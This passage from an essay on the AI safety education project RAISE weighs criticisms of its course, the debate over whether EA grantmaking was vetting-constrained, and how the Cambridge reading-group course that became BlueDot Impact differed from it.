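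Richard Ngo, who later designed the Cambridge curriculum, found this odd because he thought typical MIRI researchers were already unusually good. McCluskey explained that he meant people who were good enough to look like MIRI researchers but unlikely to be more productive than the average one. If MIRI was good at judging applicants, he expected that it would not hire RAISE's graduates.

McCluskey's description of RAISE's aims fits its mathematics course better than the two main tracks it launched in 2019, on inverse reinforcement learning and iterated amplification. The first subject came from academic machine learning, and the second from Paul Christiano, who worked outside MIRI. McCluskey's general point, that lessons can't supply original ideas, is stronger. If a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, a course that produces many competent graduates could still achieve little.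 But exceptional people also have to learn what others have tried, and a good course could save them months. Nobody knew how many such people would take RAISE's course.

Rohin Shah was more sympathetic. He wrote the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research, and he said much of its value came from helping newcomers get up to speed, a goal he was "all for". He was less excited about courses that taught the mathematical background. Such courses already existed, and he thought mathematical thinking was extremely useful for the work but mathematical knowledge mostly wasn't.

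When a reader asked Shah to explain the difference between mathematical knowledge and mathematical thinking, he replied that knowing Pythagoras's theorem is knowledge, while being able to prove it from first principles is thinking. He said that someone who works out that outliers affect means more than medians is also thinking mathematically, even without writing a formula. Shah conceded that knowledge was more useful for MIRI's kind of research, but guessed that it was still not that useful.

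His objection applies to RAISE's prerequisites course, which includes set theory and logic, but not to the two main tracks. In 2018, a commenter on *Soon a weekly AI Safety prerequisites module on LessWrong* had made a similar criticism, arguing that a graduate degree was more useful for learning to do research than for acquiring background knowledge. The commenter accepted that RAISE might fill a niche for working professionals who wanted to do MIRI's kind of theoretical research and no longer had access to university courses. A RAISE team member replied that the project only wanted to supplement existing resources, and that experts had already produced much better material on machine learning.

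That is a fair defence of a small project. Logic exercises also give students some practice in reasoning, so the course wasn't only about knowledge. But the niche was narrow, and RAISE was asking for money to serve the whole field.

### Quality and quantity

The insider who spoke to Alfrink near the end had a broader objection. According to *RAISE post-mortem*, this person thought that the field already had a lot of low-quality research and needed higher standards, and that "lowering the bar for a research-level understanding" would not raise them. If the insider was right, even an excellent team with a realistic roadmap might not have deserved much money for a course.

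But a course does not obviously lower the standard for joining the field. RAISE wanted students to understand the same research with less effort. Clearer explanations could also improve the work of people who would have joined anyway.

The insider's argument is more convincing as a point about selection. Someone who learns the field from scattered papers has shown persistence and independent judgement, and a course removes that test. Experienced researchers might then have to spend more time finding promising newcomers. RAISE had an early plan that addressed this, in which a recruiter would pick out students with strong answers to open problems. But the old test also excluded capable people who lacked time or didn't know where to begin, and neither Alfrink nor the insider had data on which group was larger.

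### "EA is vetting-constrained"

In *EA is vetting-constrained*, the essay he first posted anonymously six months before Leong's thread, Alfrink had given his own explanation for why new projects struggled to get money. He noted that EA had billions of dollars and many talented people who couldn't find jobs in it. He also estimated that at least 10 to 20 new organisations wanted to use that money to hire those people, and he personally knew at least five of the founders. He offered two hypotheses for why they weren't getting funded:

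- **High standards:** Grantmakers think the new organisations aren't good enough and would do damage, perhaps to EA's reputation with governments and universities.
- **A vetting bottleneck:** Grantmakers have too few staff to find out whether a new organisation is good, so they play safe by waiting or by funding an established one.

Hiring more grantmakers should lead to more grants if the current ones lack time, but if their standards are too high, new staff who share those standards will reject the same projects. Alfrink thought both hypotheses were probably true to some extent. He believed standards were too high, but his main proposal was more vetting.

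Alfrink gave two anecdotes about unnamed startups and didn't say that either was RAISE. One reached the interview stage with a grantmaker, was turned down, and then pressed the grantmaker for feedback. The grantmaker replied that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects, so it relied more on references. The other startup contacted at least four grantmakers, and three of them deferred to the fourth. The fourth postponed its decision from November to December, then until after the holidays, and still hadn't replied when Alfrink wrote about it. It had said it lacked the capacity to review the application properly.

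These stories are only moderate evidence for a bottleneck. Alfrink heard them from the applicants' side, and a grantmaker with doubts about a founder may find it easier to cite a lack of expertise than to voice those doubts. He also quoted 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, which blamed a shortage of grantmakers but also of qualified people to lead projects.

His last piece of evidence was that EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, seemed to spend most of its money on safe bets. A commenter pointed out that he had linked to grants from August 2018, and that the two rounds since then had included less established projects.

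### What grantmakers replied

Denise Melchin managed the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects that build up EA itself. She had just run its first open application round, and received so few applications that she could have spent more time on vetting. The fund supported about a quarter. She was reasonably confident that about half fell short, and didn't investigate those further. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and looking into them generally confirmed her first impression.

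Melchin concluded that her area was short of mentoring and active outreach, not vetting. A year later she said this was still true and that the fund received about 12 applications per round. At the same proportions, it would fund three of these, quickly reject six and consider three borderline.

Melchin limited her claims to her own area. The Long-Term Future Fund had nearly 100 applicants in April 2019, about eight times her usual number per round, so its managers could have been short of time even if she wasn't. She also didn't investigate the quick rejections, so her figures can't show whether any of them were mistakes.

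Claire Zabel, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA projects, thought Alfrink was roughly right but that vetting wasn't quite the bottleneck. Grantmakers had already funded some of the easiest cases, and each new grant took more effort. Sometimes they had to vet a confusing proposal or people they didn't know. Some teams were inexperienced and needed advice. If grantmakers thought a team was working on the wrong thing, the two sides had to compare their reasoning until one changed its mind. Grantmakers also had to find some of the projects themselves.

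Zabel gave no figures. She suspected that lowering Open Philanthropy's bar would be bad for the world, but said she couldn't easily explain why. She wanted EA to produce more experienced grantmakers and mentors.

Jan Kulveit, whose summer school the Long-Term Future Fund had supported, thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts with good judgement, and that new staff at a fund would still have to consult them. Another commenter doubted this, arguing that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in the fields they invest in and rely heavily on the strength of the founding team.

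### Which explanation fits RAISE

Habryka already had an opinion of RAISE's product by April 2019, so the high-standards hypothesis fits the fund's refusal better than a lack of time does. But his objection in September was that he didn't think this team could make a good course, not that he was worried about EA's reputation.

Zabel's description fits RAISE best. Habryka thought the team was inexperienced and was teaching the wrong things, and Zabel had used both problems as examples of when a project needed more than a yes or no answer. Alfrink got the kind of conversation she described, but only after the refusal, when RAISE was nearly out of money and had already built the course.

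So a shortage of grantmakers' time could still have hurt RAISE. A manager with a few spare hours in 2018 might have told Alfrink the same things before he spent another year on the project. He might not have listened, though, since he thought before the launch that a good course would win over doubters.

He did at least learn why people doubted RAISE, but another rejection came with no explanation. In a December 2021 comment on *EA is vetting-constrained*, he wrote that he had recently applied to the EA Meta Fund with a project he gave a 20% chance of approval. The rejection said only "No", which he estimated gave him about 0.3 bits of information. This is correct, since an answer expected with 80% probability carries log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, bits.

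### The course that used existing readings

In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to *RAISE post-mortem* about AGI Safety Fundamentals, which he thought was promising. He was surprised to find that it differed from RAISE more in its use of existing materials than in having more funding, more time or more senior staff. He thought using existing materials made a course "orders of magnitude easier" to produce and let the Cambridge organisers concentrate on delivery. He was perplexed that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of this.

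RAISE had already partly thought of this, since its amplification track and prerequisites course both relied on existing texts. It had allowed four weeks to publish the amplification track and about ten for the inverse reinforcement learning track, which it wrote itself. That would fit with adapting being quicker. But the tracks differed in length and subject, and RAISE published no record of its hours on each, so these figures aren't enough to confirm a difference as large as Alfrink claimed.

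RAISE also had a reason to write its own explanations. Its LessWrong profile listed an essay on "research debt" as an inspiration. Research debt is the badly explained ideas that pile up in a field until somebody explains them well.

Moreover, most of the Cambridge readings had not been published when RAISE began. The curriculum for the round starting in January 2022 had 27 dated core readings in its seven main weeks. Only five were from 2017 or earlier, and 19 were from 2019 or later. Alfrink could have put together a reading list in 2017, but making a good one would have been harder.

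The Cambridge course also relied on facilitators, whereas RAISE had designed its course around online lessons and assignments that needed no human marker. Cambridge participants were put into groups of four to six, and each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half every week. A facilitator can help when a reading is unclear, and a weekly meeting gives people a reason to keep going. One round in 2021 had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

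This kind of teaching can cost money. A few weeks after Alfrink's note, the organisers announced they would pay each facilitator $1,000 for the next round. Paying 25 facilitators would cost $25,000, close to the $30,000 RAISE had sought for its first year.

Ngo told Alfrink that he, too, was confused about why he hadn't suggested existing readings when they discussed RAISE. He had used them in Cambridge partly because he had no time to write much himself. He thought it was more important than the choice of readings to start with a specific group of people and make the simplest thing that solved their problem, and he had asked himself what would have helped him when he was new. RAISE had started with a plan to cover the whole field. Ngo's explanation accounts for more of the difference than the readings alone, but both men were speaking in hindsight about two projects that differed in many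 ways, so their comparison can't establish how RAISE would have done with a reading list and discussion groups.

The Cambridge course grew into BlueDot Impact, which launched its first AI safety course under that name in 2022, with 400 participants. By late 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it had 20 staff, had raised $71 million, and had taught more than 10,000 people through free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It had also awarded $12.6 million in grants. Open Philanthropy supported it in June 2022 and recommended another £300,000 a year later, according to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)*. Good Ventures also lists a grant of $25,649,888 in June 2025 for general support over three years. That is about $8.5 million a year, or nearly 300 times RAISE's first yearly target. Other groups use a similar format. MIT AI Alignment's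 *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), for example, was an eight-week reading group that met in small sections. BlueDot's largest grants came after thousands of people had taken its courses, which is compatible with Alfrink's view that money was not the main reason the Cambridge course got started.
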